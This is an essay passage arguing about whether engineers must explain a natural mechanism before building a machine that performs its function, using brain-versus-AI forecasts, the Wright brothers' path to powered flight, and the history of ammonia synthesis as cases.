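# Whether We Must Explain a Biological Process Before We Can Engineer It, and What This Shows About Predicting AI

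## What the argument claims and what it assumes

Nobody can yet explain how brains produce intelligence, and people often conclude from this that machines will not match brains, either ever or for a long time. This is the argument from missing explanation, and people have reasoned the same way about other natural processes that science understood poorly. If the inference is sound, the pace of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) depends on neuroscience, and forecasters should mostly watch that field. If it is not, machines could become very capable while the brain stays as puzzling as it is now.

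Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for his early work on virtual reality, stated the argument in a 2014 New York Times column by Maureen Dowd: "We don't yet understand how brains work, so we can't build one." Dylan Love's *Why We Can't Yet Build True Artificial Intelligence, Explained In One Sentence* treated this as a sufficient explanation of why true AI was not coming soon. Peter Kassan, another computer scientist, had made the argument at greater length in the magazine *Skeptic* in 2006. Following the philosopher John Searle, he noted that neuroscience has no unifying theory like the germ theory of disease in medicine or plate tectonics in geology. He concluded, "We don't know what to build, much less how to build it."

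### The unstated premise

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Science cannot yet explain how brains produce intelligence.
2. Engineers can build a machine that performs a function of some natural system only after someone has explained the mechanism by which the natural system performs it.
3. So engineers cannot yet build an intelligent machine.

A function here is what a process achieves, such as staying aloft or answering a question, described without saying how. A mechanism is the parts and steps by which a particular system achieves it. The second premise is unstated in Lanier's sentence and only implied by the word "so", but the conclusion does not follow without it.

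Few people dispute the first premise, but it is vaguer than it looks. In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science journalist John Horgan asked the economist Robin Hanson why engineers should be able to emulate brains that scientists cannot explain. Hanson answered that explaining "isn't all or nothing". Researchers understand muscle, bone, blood and skin only in part, and eyes and ears rather better, yet working replacements exist for many such systems. So it matters what remains unexplained and how much of it.

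The conclusion, as stated, includes no date. An author who concludes "never" must also assume that the explanation will never come, or that nobody could use it in a machine. The computer scientist Peter Denning makes a similar assumption. According to *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, a publisher's announcement of his 2026 book *Turing's Mistake*, he argues that much human skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but cannot state it as rules, and that nobody can encode what people cannot state. His argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means human-level intelligence. Most authors use the term for a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks, but definitions vary, and a machine might meet one and not another. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith also argue for "never", on mathematical grounds.

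To conclude "not soon", an author only has to add that the explanation is a long way off. Love read Lanier in this sense, and Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, made a similar forecast when he predicted that the complexity of the brain would slow progress in AI. People still make the weak form of the argument. In March 2026 Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, told CNN that he saw no sign that people understood the brain well enough for AI to replace a human being, who has emotions and wants to help others. But he would not rule it out. Gizmodo's *‘I Don’t Use AI Much’* quotes him as saying, "You can't say something can't happen".

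One machine that performs a natural function while the natural mechanism remains unexplained is enough to refute the hidden premise as a general law, and both deductions then fail. A softer version of the weak form would survive such a counterexample, because it claims only that explanation usually helps, so that success within a given time is less likely without it.

### Mystery and the person who is mystified

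The strong form appeals to people largely because some things feel mysterious in themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, criticized this feeling in a 2007 essay, *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions*. "Ignorance exists in the map, not in the territory", he wrote. If someone cannot explain a phenomenon, that is a fact about the person's state of mind, not about the phenomenon. His example is vitalism, the doctrine that living matter contains a special force which no lifeless chemistry could replace. Friedrich Wöhler weakened the doctrine when he synthesized urea, a component of urine that vitalists had thought only organisms could produce. Yudkowsky also criticizes Lord Kelvin for placing the influence of life on matter "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". He does not address the last three words, which limit the claim to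 the science of Kelvin's own day, but his logical point does not depend on Kelvin.

Turing (1950), the paper that proposed what people now call the Turing test, describes a program that was simple to its author but a mystery to anyone who saw only its output. Alan Turing was replying to those who infer that no laws govern human behaviour because we have failed to find any. He argued that we are never in a position to say that we have searched enough and that there are no such laws. As an example, he gave a small program he had written for the computer at Manchester, using only 1,000 units of storage. When a user typed in a sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number not yet tried.

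Yudkowsky's point weakens the claim that something can never be built more than the claim that it won't be built soon. If mystery reflects the inquirer's ignorance, then however mysterious a thing is today, that doesn't show it will always be out of reach. But engineers' own ignorance may well slow them down, and Yudkowsky's point does not rule that out. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, goes further and counts the brain's mysteriousness as almost no evidence that powerful AI will be hard to build. He argues that evolution tends to produce mysterious designs even where simple ones would do nearly as well. This claim about evolution needs its own evidence.

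A different source of support for the hidden premise is a sentence that the physicist Richard Feynman left on his blackboard: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Feynman's sentence makes creation a test of understanding. Whoever understands a thing, it implies, can create it. The hidden premise makes understanding a condition of creation, so that whoever creates a thing must understand it. These are converses, and neither follows from the other. Cooks made mayonnaise long before anyone could say what an emulsifier was. (Feynman's own sentence is not literally true either, since astronomers understand a good deal about stars.)

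### Copying, emulating and substituting

"Build one", in Lanier's sentence, means build a brain. Love takes this to mean that we must understand "that which we're trying to clone". But an engineer who wants intelligence might be attempting any of three things, and each requires different knowledge.

Copying means physically reproducing the natural system. Wozniak joked to CNN that everyone already knows how to make a brain, and that it "takes nine months". This is a fair but limited counterexample, because parents need no neuroscience. An engineer assembling a brain from parts would need to know far more: what the parts are, how they are arranged, and how to put them together and keep them alive. That knowledge still would not explain how the parts produce thought.

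Emulating means simulating the natural mechanism on a computer. According to Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, this requires a database of low-level facts about a brain and the local rules by which its components change from moment to moment, but not an understanding of the whole. Hanson, in his answer to Horgan, compares the task to running old software on a new computer. One can work out what the old program does and rewrite it, or write an emulator that makes the new machine behave like the old one, so the old program runs without anyone understanding it. For a brain, he says, this would take cheap computers, sufficiently detailed scans, and a model of how each type of cell processes signals. He expected all of these within roughly a century.

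The writer Timothy Lee, whom Hanson quotes in *Signal Mappers Decouple*, found a weak point in the computer analogy. People design computers to a specification, which lists the details an emulator must reproduce and those it may ignore, and nobody has written one for the brain. Hanson answers, in a passage Lee reproduces in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, that the engineer need only identify the key internal signals and how each part maps its inputs to its outputs, which are a tiny fraction of everything physically going on. As proof he offers the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears. The ears show that a replacement can leave out most of an organ's physics. They show less about the cortex, because an artificial ear sends its signals to a living brain that does the rest of the processing, and its designers had a fairly good idea of which signals mattered. Lee's objection therefore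 implies that an engineer must know which of the brain's details matter, though still not why the whole brain thinks.

Kassan estimated that the human cortex has about a thousand trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells), and held that a model must track at least ten thousand numbers for each. The computer might then have to update some ten billion billion numbers a thousand times a second. He saw no hope of modelling the brain at all without a detailed chemical model of the synapse. This is a serious objection to emulating the brain, but it doesn't apply to machines that contain no model of a synapse, which Kassan argued against separately.

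Another objection is that a simulation is never the real thing. The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* gives the example of a computer model of a fire, which does not set the computer alight. That is true, and it is why emulating something is a different aim from copying it. But whether the difference matters depends largely on the function, since a simulated calculator gives real sums even though a simulated fire gives no heat. When the product of intelligence is a proof or a translation, it seems more like the sum than the heat. Whether the same holds for feeling is a separate question, and Wozniak's list mixes the two questions by including emotions and caring about things.

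Substituting means achieving the function by another mechanism, as an aeroplane does when it flies without flapping. The engineer has to know what function is wanted and find some mechanism that delivers it. Nature's mechanism may or may not provide a hint. Lanier's sentence is quite plausible when applied to copying and emulating a brain. But "we can't build an intelligent machine" doesn't follow from "we can't build a brain", because an intelligent machine could be a substitute that works by a different mechanism.

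### Three levels of description

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, gave the standard terms for describing what a substitute shares with its original. In 1982 he distinguished three levels for describing anything that processes information: what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on.

When a person and a pocket calculator each add 47 and 38, they do the same thing at the top level: both compute a sum and get 85. Their procedures differ somewhat. The person adds 7 and 8, writes down 5, carries 1 and adds up the tens, while a typical calculator holds the numbers in some binary form and carries between binary places. Their hardware is entirely different, nerve cells in one case and transistors in the other. People built adding machines without being able to explain how nerve cells do addition, and no one distrusts calculators for that reason.

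Addition is an easy example, however, because its top level is completely known. *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a University of Edinburgh teaching note, lists the rules from Marr's example of a cash register: buying nothing costs nothing, the order and grouping of the goods make no difference, and returning an item cancels its price. Those rules define addition exactly, but nobody has a comparable list for intelligence. Marr considered the top level the most important, and a defender of the argument can still claim that engineers must know what they are trying to compute, even if they may ignore the nerve cells.

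Steven Byrnes, a researcher on brain-like AI, addresses this directly in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*. His example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about thirty nerve cells in crustaceans. Researchers have mapped its wiring, but after decades of recording and modelling they still cannot fully explain how it works. The cluster produces a rhythm, which a programmer can do in one line of code. Byrnes argues more generally that if a brain circuit does something useful, people can find out what that is and write their own code for it. He is most confident of this for the neocortex, the outer sheet of the brain, which he regards as a fairly uniform learning machine. He is much less sure about the brainstem and the hypothalamus, where an instinct may help in 500 situations and hurt in 499 others, with no simple explanation for why it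 exists.

The crustacean case refutes the idea that we must understand a mechanism before we can replace it. It supports the generalisation less strongly, because a rhythm is about the simplest function there is, whereas nobody can write down, at any length, what it is to hold a sensible conversation.

### What the builders understand

The builders of a machine could understand three different things. The first is the natural mechanism, such as the one neuroscientists look for in the brain. The second is the physics or mathematics of the task, meaning the laws that any solution must obey, whatever it is made of. The third is the machine itself. The hidden premise is only about the natural mechanism, but people who defend or attack it often cite understanding of the task or the machine.

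The makers of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, understood chess and the machine they were building without having a theory of the chess master's brain. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their book on the dangers of AI, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that programmers wrote Deep Blue by hand, and that anyone can inspect its code and see what each part does.

In a 1996 experiment that Byrnes also describes, Adrian Thompson produced a working circuit that he could not fully explain. He used artificial evolution to configure a chip, keeping and varying the circuits that were best at telling two tones apart. The winning circuit used only 37 logic gates, which had seemed too few for the task. It used some of its transistors in ways no designer would have chosen, and apparently relied on stray electrical influences between components. The drawback of working without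 a full explanation was that the circuit behaved differently on other chips of nominally the same type.

Most current AI resembles Thompson's circuit more than Deep Blue. A neural network is a program made of many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine how strongly each of its simple units responds to the others. The idea comes from a model of the nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. The resemblance to biology has not gone much further, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) contrasts such networks with the great variety of cells in a real brain. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the parameters. A computer runs the network on an example or a task, scores the output, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A language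 model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, gets much of its training by predicting the next piece of a text.

Training bears on the retreat to Marr's top level because builders do not have to define conversation. They need only examples of it or some way to score attempts, which is much less than a theory. In 2017 the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote that it had come to seem possible to build an AGI that "doesn't involve qualitatively new ideas" about how intelligence works. Robert Long and Bergal quote the passage in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*. His claim, then a conjecture about where existing methods might lead, contradicts the hidden premise.

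Turing anticipated the outline of this in 1950. He guessed that a program able to pass his test would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits a day, sixty programmers might write that much in fifty years, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He preferred to write a program that simulated a child's mind and then educate it, partly through reward and punishment signals that made the behaviour before them more or less likely to recur. The experimenter would test how well one child machine learned, then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection, and hoped it would be faster. He had taught one such machine a few things, but thought his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He added that the teacher may well remain "very largely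 ignorant of quite what is going on inside" but still be able to predict the pupil's behaviour to some extent.

Kassan saw the same feature in 2006 and thought it was fatal. He wrote that software of this kind has no detailed specification to test it against, and that nobody can fix it when it goes wrong because its behaviour comes from an untraceable network of interconnections. Developers now change the behaviour of such networks without tracing the interconnections, mostly by training them further. They often cannot say exactly what they have changed.

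## Powered flight, achieved before bird flight was understood

On 17 December 1903 Orville Wright flew a powered aeroplane for twelve seconds at Kill Devil Hill, North Carolina. Nobody at the time could fully explain how birds fly, and physicists had no accepted theory of why a wing lifts. People therefore often cite flight against the argument from missing explanation, and it does refute the hidden premise as a general law. But the Wright brothers had spent years learning what they needed to know, mostly about air and wings rather than birds.

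### Wings and birds in 1900

Some large birds can sail for hours without flapping. In *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, Wilbur Wright (1901) told the Western Society of Engineers that what sustains such birds "is not definitely known". He thought, correctly, that it was almost certainly a rising current of air. But he did not think a builder had to settle the matter, because whatever held up the bird could hold up a machine as well once people learned to use it.

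Physicists already had equations for moving fluids but could not solve them for a real wing. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, theoretical analysis "played no role" in the Wrights' success. Experimenters worked instead from tables of measured air pressure, which gave conflicting values. Orville and Wilbur Wright recalled in *The Early History of the Airplane* that the recognised authorities differed by 50 per cent even in the simplest case, a wind striking a flat plate head-on.

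Some of the most useful data came from birds. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, studied the wings of storks and other birds, built replicas and measured their lift, work that took nearly twenty years according to *The Stepping Stones of Flight* (Greydanus, 2020). He found that a curved surface gives more lift and less resistance than a flat one. He then built gliders and made some two thousand flights before a fall killed him in 1896. Engineers thus learned from birds that a curved wing works better, long before anyone could explain why.

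### Newcomb's case against the flying machine

Simon Newcomb, an eminent American astronomer, published his first attack on the flying machine, *Is the Airship Coming?* (1901), in the same month as Wilbur Wright's lecture. He wrote that a model bird would fly if it moved its wings like a real one and weighed no more, and that making one was in a sense "a problem of nothing but applied mechanics". He did not base his attack on any mystery about birds.

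Newcomb's main objection was about size. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its volume, and so its weight, by eight, but its wing area by only four. Each square foot of wing must then carry twice the load. Making the parts thinner would save weight but lose strength. He inferred that the first successful machine would be the smallest possible one, made by a watchmaker and able to carry nothing heavier than an insect. Animals seemed to support this, since most fliers are tiny and the condor was said to fly with difficulty after a large meal. He thought someone would have to discover a new metal or a new force before a machine could carry a man.

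Newcomb returned to the subject in *The Independent* on 22 October 1903 (the date is from Today in Science History), and later reprinted the article, with parts of the earlier one, in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. There he added that a bird carries its own brain, whereas a machine must carry a man, about 150 pounds of dead weight. He called engines and batteries "crude and clumsy" replacements for muscle. Because only speed kept an aeroplane up, he could not see how the pilot would stop without falling.

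Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that a builder could enlarge a machine by changing its design, so that it amounted to many small machines combined. Newcomb agreed, and said that his law applied only to machines "on the same model throughout". That left him without a proof that flight was impossible, because engineers don't have to keep to one model. Even so, he claimed to have demonstrated that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces would produce a flying machine, and he called this demonstration about as complete as a physical demonstration could be.

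The size law is correct as far as it goes, but a better engine can supply the extra power that a larger machine needs. Lift grows with wing area and with the square of speed. To carry twice the load on each square foot of wing, a machine doubled in size must fly about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of two). If its shape stays the same, air resistance stays a fixed fraction of weight, so resistance grows eightfold. Power is resistance times speed, so the machine needs about eleven times the power for eight times the weight, or 1.4 times the power per pound. The engineer Octave Chanute, introducing Wilbur Wright's lecture, said that the lightest steam engines had gone from 60 pounds per horsepower to 10 in fifteen years. By this reckoning, that improvement would be enough for about five doublings in size, although it would not make the frame any stronger.

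Newcomb also overlooked existing evidence. In May 1896 Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, launched an unpiloted, steam-driven machine that weighed 25 pounds and flew some 3,300 feet. Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History but Didn’t Have the Right Stuff* (2021) quotes Bell, who watched the flight, as saying that when the steam ran out, the machine "settled down so softly and gently" that it was ready for another trial. Five years later Newcomb predicted a flyer that could carry only an insect, and warned that any machine whose engine stopped would drop like a wounded bird, although Lilienthal's gliders had flown without an engine.

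Newcomb came closest to the argument from missing explanation when he remarked that flight needed "a great discovery, not a great invention". He had in mind something like the cause of gravitation, which people might then learn to control. He wrongly assumed that progress on an old problem must come from some unknown agency, when it came from known materials, better engines and careful measurement. In October 1908, three years after the Wrights had flown for miles at a time, The Dominion's *The Limits of Flight* reported that he still did not accept that practical progress had been very great.

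### What the Wrights did

Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into three parts: wings, power, and balance and steering. He considered the first two partly solved. An 8,000-pound machine had lifted itself and reached 30 to 40 miles an hour, but it failed because nobody could balance and steer it. Pilots needed practice, but Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. The brothers therefore began with gliders, which they hoped to fly like kites in a steady wind, with a man on board for hours at a time.

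Lilienthal had balanced by shifting his body. The Wrights thought this could not work for large machines, because the forces that upset a machine grow with its wings while the pilot's weight stays the same. They decided to twist the wings instead, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle than the other and the wind would supply the force to restore balance.

The Wright brothers tried their first glider at Kitty Hawk in 1900. According to Lilienthal's tables, its 165 square feet of wing should have held it up in a wind of 21 miles an hour with the wings tilted at 3 degrees, but it took a wind of about 25 miles an hour and a tilt of nearly 20 degrees. The twisting wings worked well, as did a small movable surface in front that controlled climb and descent. The brothers got only about two minutes of practice, though they had planned on hours.

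For 1901 they almost doubled the wing area, to 308 square feet. The standard calculation was:

lift = *k* × *V*² × *S* × *c*

Here *V* is the wind speed in miles an hour and *S* is the wing area in square feet. The Smeaton coefficient, *k*, gives the pressure on a flat plate facing the wind, and engineers took it to be 0.005. The factor *c* adjusts this for a particular wing at a particular angle, and Lilienthal's value for a curved wing at 3 degrees was 0.545. A wind of 17 miles an hour should therefore have lifted 0.005 × 17² × 308 × 0.545, or about 243 pounds, just enough to hold up the machine and its operator, who together weighed 240 pounds. But such a wind would not hold up even the empty machine, which weighed 100 pounds.

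Wilbur Wright put the actual lift at scarcely a third of the calculated amount and suspected several errors. The brothers' wind gauge read nearly 15 per cent too high, *k* was probably at least 20 per cent too large, and Lilienthal's *c* was nearly 50 per cent too large. Because the formula squares speed, correcting all three errors reduces the expected lift to roughly 40 per cent of the calculated amount. The brothers also found that two wings, one above the other, lift somewhat less per square foot than a single wing.

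The Wrights then stopped relying on other people's numbers, because, as they later wrote, "truth and error were everywhere so intimately mixed as to be undistinguishable". Beginning in the autumn of 1901, they built measuring instruments and used them in a wind tunnel. They tabulated results for nearly 50 model wings at angles from 0 to 45 degrees, in steps of 2.5, for a total of roughly 900 readings.

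The Wright brothers measured more pressure on a square plate at 30 degrees to the wind than at 45, a result so odd that they doubted their instruments. To check it, they made a weathervane from two plates set at 80 degrees to each other. If their tables were right, the vane could not stay pointed straight into the wind, because the slightest turn would increase the pressure on the plate at the smaller angle and push the vane further round. When they tested the vane, it turned away from the wind as predicted.

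The glider they flew in the autumn of 1902 confirmed the tables at full size. They made nearly a thousand glides, some of more than 600 feet and some in winds of 36 miles an hour. They also solved a control problem that had appeared the year before. When the pilot twisted the wings, the side at the steeper angle should have risen, but it also met more resistance, slowed down and sank. A fixed vertical tail made this worse, so the brothers replaced it with a movable rudder that worked with the wing twisting. A pilot could now control the machine about all three axes: pitch with the front surface, roll with the wings and yaw with the rudder.

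The Wrights had expected to borrow a theory of propellers from marine engineers, but the engineers had only rules of thumb, even after a century of using propellers. The brothers could not run a long series of trials, so they set out to understand propellers well enough to design one by calculation alone. They treated the propeller as a wing travelling along a spiral, and argued for months about how to combine its motions before they could apply their own tables. Their first propellers turned 66 per cent of the engine's power into useful work, about a third more than Langley or the inventor Hiram Maxim had obtained.

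The engine was a minor problem by comparison. They wanted one that produced 8 horsepower and weighed no more than 200 pounds. No manufacturer offered one they trusted, so they built their own with their mechanic, Charles Taylor, and it produced about 12 horsepower. On 17 December 1903 they made four flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds and covering 852 feet over the ground against the wind. They still didn't have full control. In tight turns the machine sometimes rolled over sideways whatever the pilot did, and the brothers did not fully fix this until the end of September 1905.

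The Wrights built a working airplane without an explanation of bird flight or a general theory of lift, but they did need knowledge of the task. Most of that knowledge came from measurements, so they knew how much a given wing would lift but not why. The propeller shows that an explanation is worth having when it saves money and time. They might have found a good propeller by trial with enough of both, but reasoning required less.

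### The theory of lift

The modern theory treats the flow past a wing as the sum of two motions, a straight stream and a circulation of air around the wing. The circulation adds to the speed of the air above the wing and subtracts from it below. Pressure is lower where the air moves faster, so the wing feels a net upward force. For a long wing the lift on each unit of its length is

*L* = ρ*V*Γ

where ρ is the density of the air, *V* the speed of flight and Γ the strength of the circulation.

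The English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed the idea in the 1890s. Martin Kutta, a German mathematician, published a calculation of lift in 1902, a year before the first flight, but the Wrights did not use it. Nikolai Joukowski in Russia published his own treatment in 1906.

British mathematicians dismissed Lanchester's idea, partly from snobbery, according to the magazine *Flying*, because he had gone to a technical school. They also had a good reason, since in a fluid without friction, a flow that starts with no circulation can never acquire any. Ludwig Prandtl, working in Germany, answered this objection in 1904. He showed that friction matters in a thin layer next to the surface, where the rotation originates, even when it is negligible everywhere else. According to the publisher's description of David Bloor's history *The Enigma of the Aerofoil*, the British resisted the circulation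 theory for more than a decade, even after they had found the failings of their own theory. A lecture at the University of Iowa (2003) dates Prandtl's result on the most efficient distribution of lift along a wing of finite length to 1918–1919, by which time air forces had fought a world war with aeroplanes.

### Whether engines set the date

Kokotajlo suspected instead that engine power per unit of weight decided when people could fly, and that they flew soon after engines matched the muscles of birds. Halfway through his first draft, he looked up the Wrights' engine and found that its power per unit of weight was close to that of bird muscle. He then hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines, mainly those built before 1910. The resulting graph shows engines improving over time and flight arriving at about the time they matched bird muscle. He concluded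 that insight and experiment mattered for determining who invented the aeroplane, "but not for determining which decade" it appeared in.

Kokotajlo lists several gaps in the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines. Most of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive, which understates the engines' power for their weight, though the figures for the two best steam engines need no such correction. The figure for birds comes from a single species. Kokotajlo doubts that any of this would change the overall picture. He calls the case only weak evidence about AI, where he treats compute as the counterpart of engine power. He also found that human muscle at its best delivers about a tenth of the power of bird muscle for its weight, which helps to explain why people who tried to fly by flapping wings failed.

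Langley's assistant Charles Manly built an engine of about 52 horsepower for Langley's full-size machine, the Great Aerodrome. It weighed 2.4 pounds per horsepower, the best ratio in the world until 1906, according to Google Arts & Culture. *1903 Engine* gives Taylor's figures for the Wrights' engine as 180 pounds and 12 horsepower, or 15 pounds per horsepower. The exact ratio depends on which accessories are included in the weight, but Langley's engine was roughly six times better. Even so, his machine fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December, nine days before the Wrights flew.

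Langley had simply enlarged his successful models. Peter Jakab, a Smithsonian curator quoted in Air & Space Magazine, says the frame could not bear the loads at about four times the size. Newcomb had limited his law to this case, and here he was right. The Wrights avoided this problem by changing the design, adopting Chanute's pair of wings braced like a truss bridge, which is strong for its weight. Jakab also faults Langley's controls, because the tail moved only up and down and the rudder sat where it had little effect. Langley had measured air forces too, on a large whirling arm, but he concluded from his data that faster flight needs less power. The Wrights examined his figures for small angles and thought many of his conclusions "little better than guesswork".

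The crash shows that a good engine was not enough, but it does not refute Kokotajlo, whose claim is about the decade. In 1901 Wilbur Wright estimated that a flying machine would need about 6 horsepower from a 100-pound engine, and said that several builders had already made engines half as heavy for their power. If he was right, the lack of control and reliable data delayed flight by only a couple of years after suitable engines existed, or by about four if one counts from 1901 to the fully controllable machine of 1905.

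There are still two reasons to be cautious. First, the delay was short partly because Lilienthal, Chanute and the Wrights had worked on gliders while engines were still improving. Without that work, better engines might not have led to successful flight for some time, and we cannot tell from a single history how long. Second, the power a machine needs depends on what its designer knows. Better propellers and wings let the Wrights fly on 12 horsepower. When Glenn Curtiss rebuilt Langley's machine in 1914 and tried it with its old engine, which by then produced about 35 horsepower, it could not stay up for more than five seconds.

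Kokotajlo replies that a crude design would work if engines had a hundred times more power for their weight. His example was a U-shaped craft with a rotor at each tip and a low centre of gravity to keep it upright. He later admitted that a low centre of gravity does not stabilise such a craft. Early experimenters had made the same mistake by hanging the weight far below the wings, and the Wrights reported that the machine then swung like a pendulum, "in a manner destructive of all stability". Kokotajlo still holds, plausibly, that more power makes a working design easier to find, but his mistake suggests that even with abundant power, designers would still have to solve the problem of control.

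### What aeroplanes still do not match

Aeroplanes surpass birds in speed, range and load, but they cannot do everything a bird does. Kokotajlo notes that they use energy far less efficiently, and that most cannot take off from rough ground. An airliner needs a long runway and mechanics, while a pigeon can land on a branch, replace worn feathers and heal minor injuries. Aeroplanes were useful despite these limits because passengers wanted to travel quickly and airports could supply the runways and mechanics. They would still be unsuitable for a purpose that required a machine to feed itself, repair itself and land in trees.

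Bird flight is still not fully understood. Rising air explains much of soaring, the puzzle that Wilbur Wright described. Flapping is harder to explain because the wing's shape, speed and angle change throughout each beat, and the simple formula for lift assumes that all three stay constant. A comprehensive aerodynamic theory of flapping "remains an outstanding problem", according to a history of flapping machines that Kokotajlo quotes.

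Some writers dispute even the standard explanation of lift on an ordinary fixed wing. *Why It Is Possible to Fly* accepts that circulation implies lift, but argues that physicists, who needed a theory after 1903, wrongly concluded that lift always comes from circulation. This is a minority view, and most textbooks keep the standard account. The dispute is about the cause of lift, not its amount, which engineers can measure in a wind tunnel, as the Wrights did.

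## Nitrogen fixation and vaccination, two techniques that worked before their theory

Aerodynamic theory caught up with the aeroplane within about fifteen years, so we learn little from flight about how far people can improve a technique they can't explain. Two other techniques went unexplained for much longer, with opposite results. The German company BASF began making ammonia from the nitrogen in air on an industrial scale in 1913, and the industry grew enormously, although chemists did not understand how its catalyst worked until about 1980. Edward Jenner vaccinated a boy against smallpox in 1796, but nobody made a vaccine against another disease for about eighty years.

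### How bacteria fix nitrogen

Plants need nitrogen but cannot use the nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air, because its atoms are joined in pairs by a very strong bond. Breaking that bond takes 946 kilojoules per mole (28 grams) of nitrogen, according to *Mononuclear Molybdenum and Tungsten Phosphine Complexes for Catalytic Ammonia Synthesis*. Nitrogen fixation is the conversion of this gas into a usable compound such as ammonia (NH₃). In his Nobel lecture, *Reactions at Surfaces*, the chemist Gerhard Ertl (2007) quotes William Crookes's warning that the civilised nations would run short of food unless chemists learned to fix nitrogen.

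Some bacteria fix nitrogen with an enzyme called nitrogenase. Enzymes are natural catalysts, which speed up a reaction without being used up. In nitrogenase, the reaction takes place at a cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon atoms. In 1909 biologists knew that bacteria in the roots of peas and clover fixed nitrogen, but nobody had isolated the enzyme. Crystallographers worked out its structure only in the 1990s.

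Researchers have not settled how the cluster works. *Explorations of the Hydrogenation of D2 by Nitrogenase* lists at least 27 chemical steps in one cycle. The enzyme takes in eight protons and eight electrons, binds a nitrogen molecule, splits it, forms six nitrogen-hydrogen bonds, releases two molecules of ammonia and makes one of hydrogen. Chemists find it hard to isolate the intermediate stages. *A Proposed Complete‐Cycle Mechanism for Conversion of N2 to NH3 by Mo‐Nitrogenase* proposes a full sequence but calls the question "still a holy grail" after five decades of research. *Secondary-Sphere Control of Electronic Structure and Ligand Basicity in Mo-Nitrogenase* also calls the mechanism "incompletely understood". Both papers date from 2025 or later, more than a century after the chemist Fritz Haber found another way to make ammonia.

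### Equilibrium and the dispute with Nernst

Haber combined nitrogen directly with hydrogen:

N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The reaction runs in both directions, and at equilibrium ammonia breaks up as fast as it forms. A catalyst gets the mixture to equilibrium sooner but doesn't change how much ammonia is present there. Chemists could measure the equilibrium, and predict how it would shift, without knowing how the molecules react. Forming ammonia turns four molecules of gas into two, so high pressure favours ammonia. It also gives off heat, so high temperature favours the break-up.

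For a mixture that starts with three parts hydrogen to one part nitrogen, and treating the gases as ideal, the relation is

*x* / (1 − *x*)² = 0.325 × √*K* × *P*

where *x* is ammonia's share of the gas at equilibrium, *P* is the pressure in atmospheres and *K* is a constant that depends only on temperature. At 500 °C and ordinary pressure, *x* is about 0.13 per cent. Raising the pressure to 200 atmospheres makes the left-hand side 200 times as large, about 0.26, which corresponds to an *x* of about 18 per cent. At 1,000 °C the same pressure would yield only about 1 per cent. An inventor therefore needed high pressure and a catalyst that worked at around 500 °C, where the reaction is otherwise far too slow.

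Haber first measured the equilibrium at about 1,000 °C, found a tiny amount of ammonia and lost interest. Walther Nernst, a physical chemist with a new theorem for calculating equilibria from heat measurements, thought Haber's figure was too high and challenged it publicly in 1907. Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol repeated the measurements under pressure, and their new figure was closer to Nernst's calculation. Haber and Nernst were arguing over thousandths of a per cent, but the dispute brought Haber back to ammonia and gave him experience with high pressure. He later used Nernst's results as well as his own.

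Theory had already led Henry Le Chatelier to the same idea. He tried to make ammonia under pressure in 1901 and gave up after an explosion. Haber succeeded in 1909, using the rare metal osmium as his catalyst. His apparatus passed the gas over the catalyst, condensed the ammonia and recirculated the remaining gas, so the process worked even though only a small part reacted each time. In July he showed visitors from BASF a machine that made about 125 millilitres of liquid ammonia an hour.

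### The search for a catalyst

Osmium was too scarce for BASF to build an industry on. Ertl puts the world's supply at 80 kilograms. In *The development of the chemical high pressure method* (1932), Carl Bosch, the engineer whose company had bought up the supply, puts it at only a few kilograms. Uranium also worked, but oxygen and water ruined it. Alwin Mittasch, a chemist at BASF, therefore looked for something cheaper. Ertl credits him with finding, after "thousands of tests", that a material made from a Swedish iron ore worked well.

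Bosch's figure of 20,000 is the number of tests, not of different catalysts, and it includes tests from the years spent improving catalysts that already worked. His workshop built small test converters and kept 24 of them running day and night for years. The essential discovery, that adding other substances to the metal made it a better catalyst, was already in a BASF patent dated April 1910, less than a year after the July 1909 demonstration. Most of the 20,000 tests probably came later.

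A hypothesis guided the search. According to the encyclopedia entry *Mittasch, Alwin*, he assumed that the metal briefly forms a nitride, a compound with nitrogen, during the reaction. He remembered from earlier work that nitrides form best when certain stable oxides are present, so he tried mixtures. The best one combined iron with oxides of aluminium and potassium. Bosch recalled that from the outset his colleagues had "a broadly correct idea" of why mixtures worked, although they needed many years and later theory to clarify it. In the 1910 patent, they suggested that the additions formed a fine skeleton inside the metal, which kept its surface from deteriorating.

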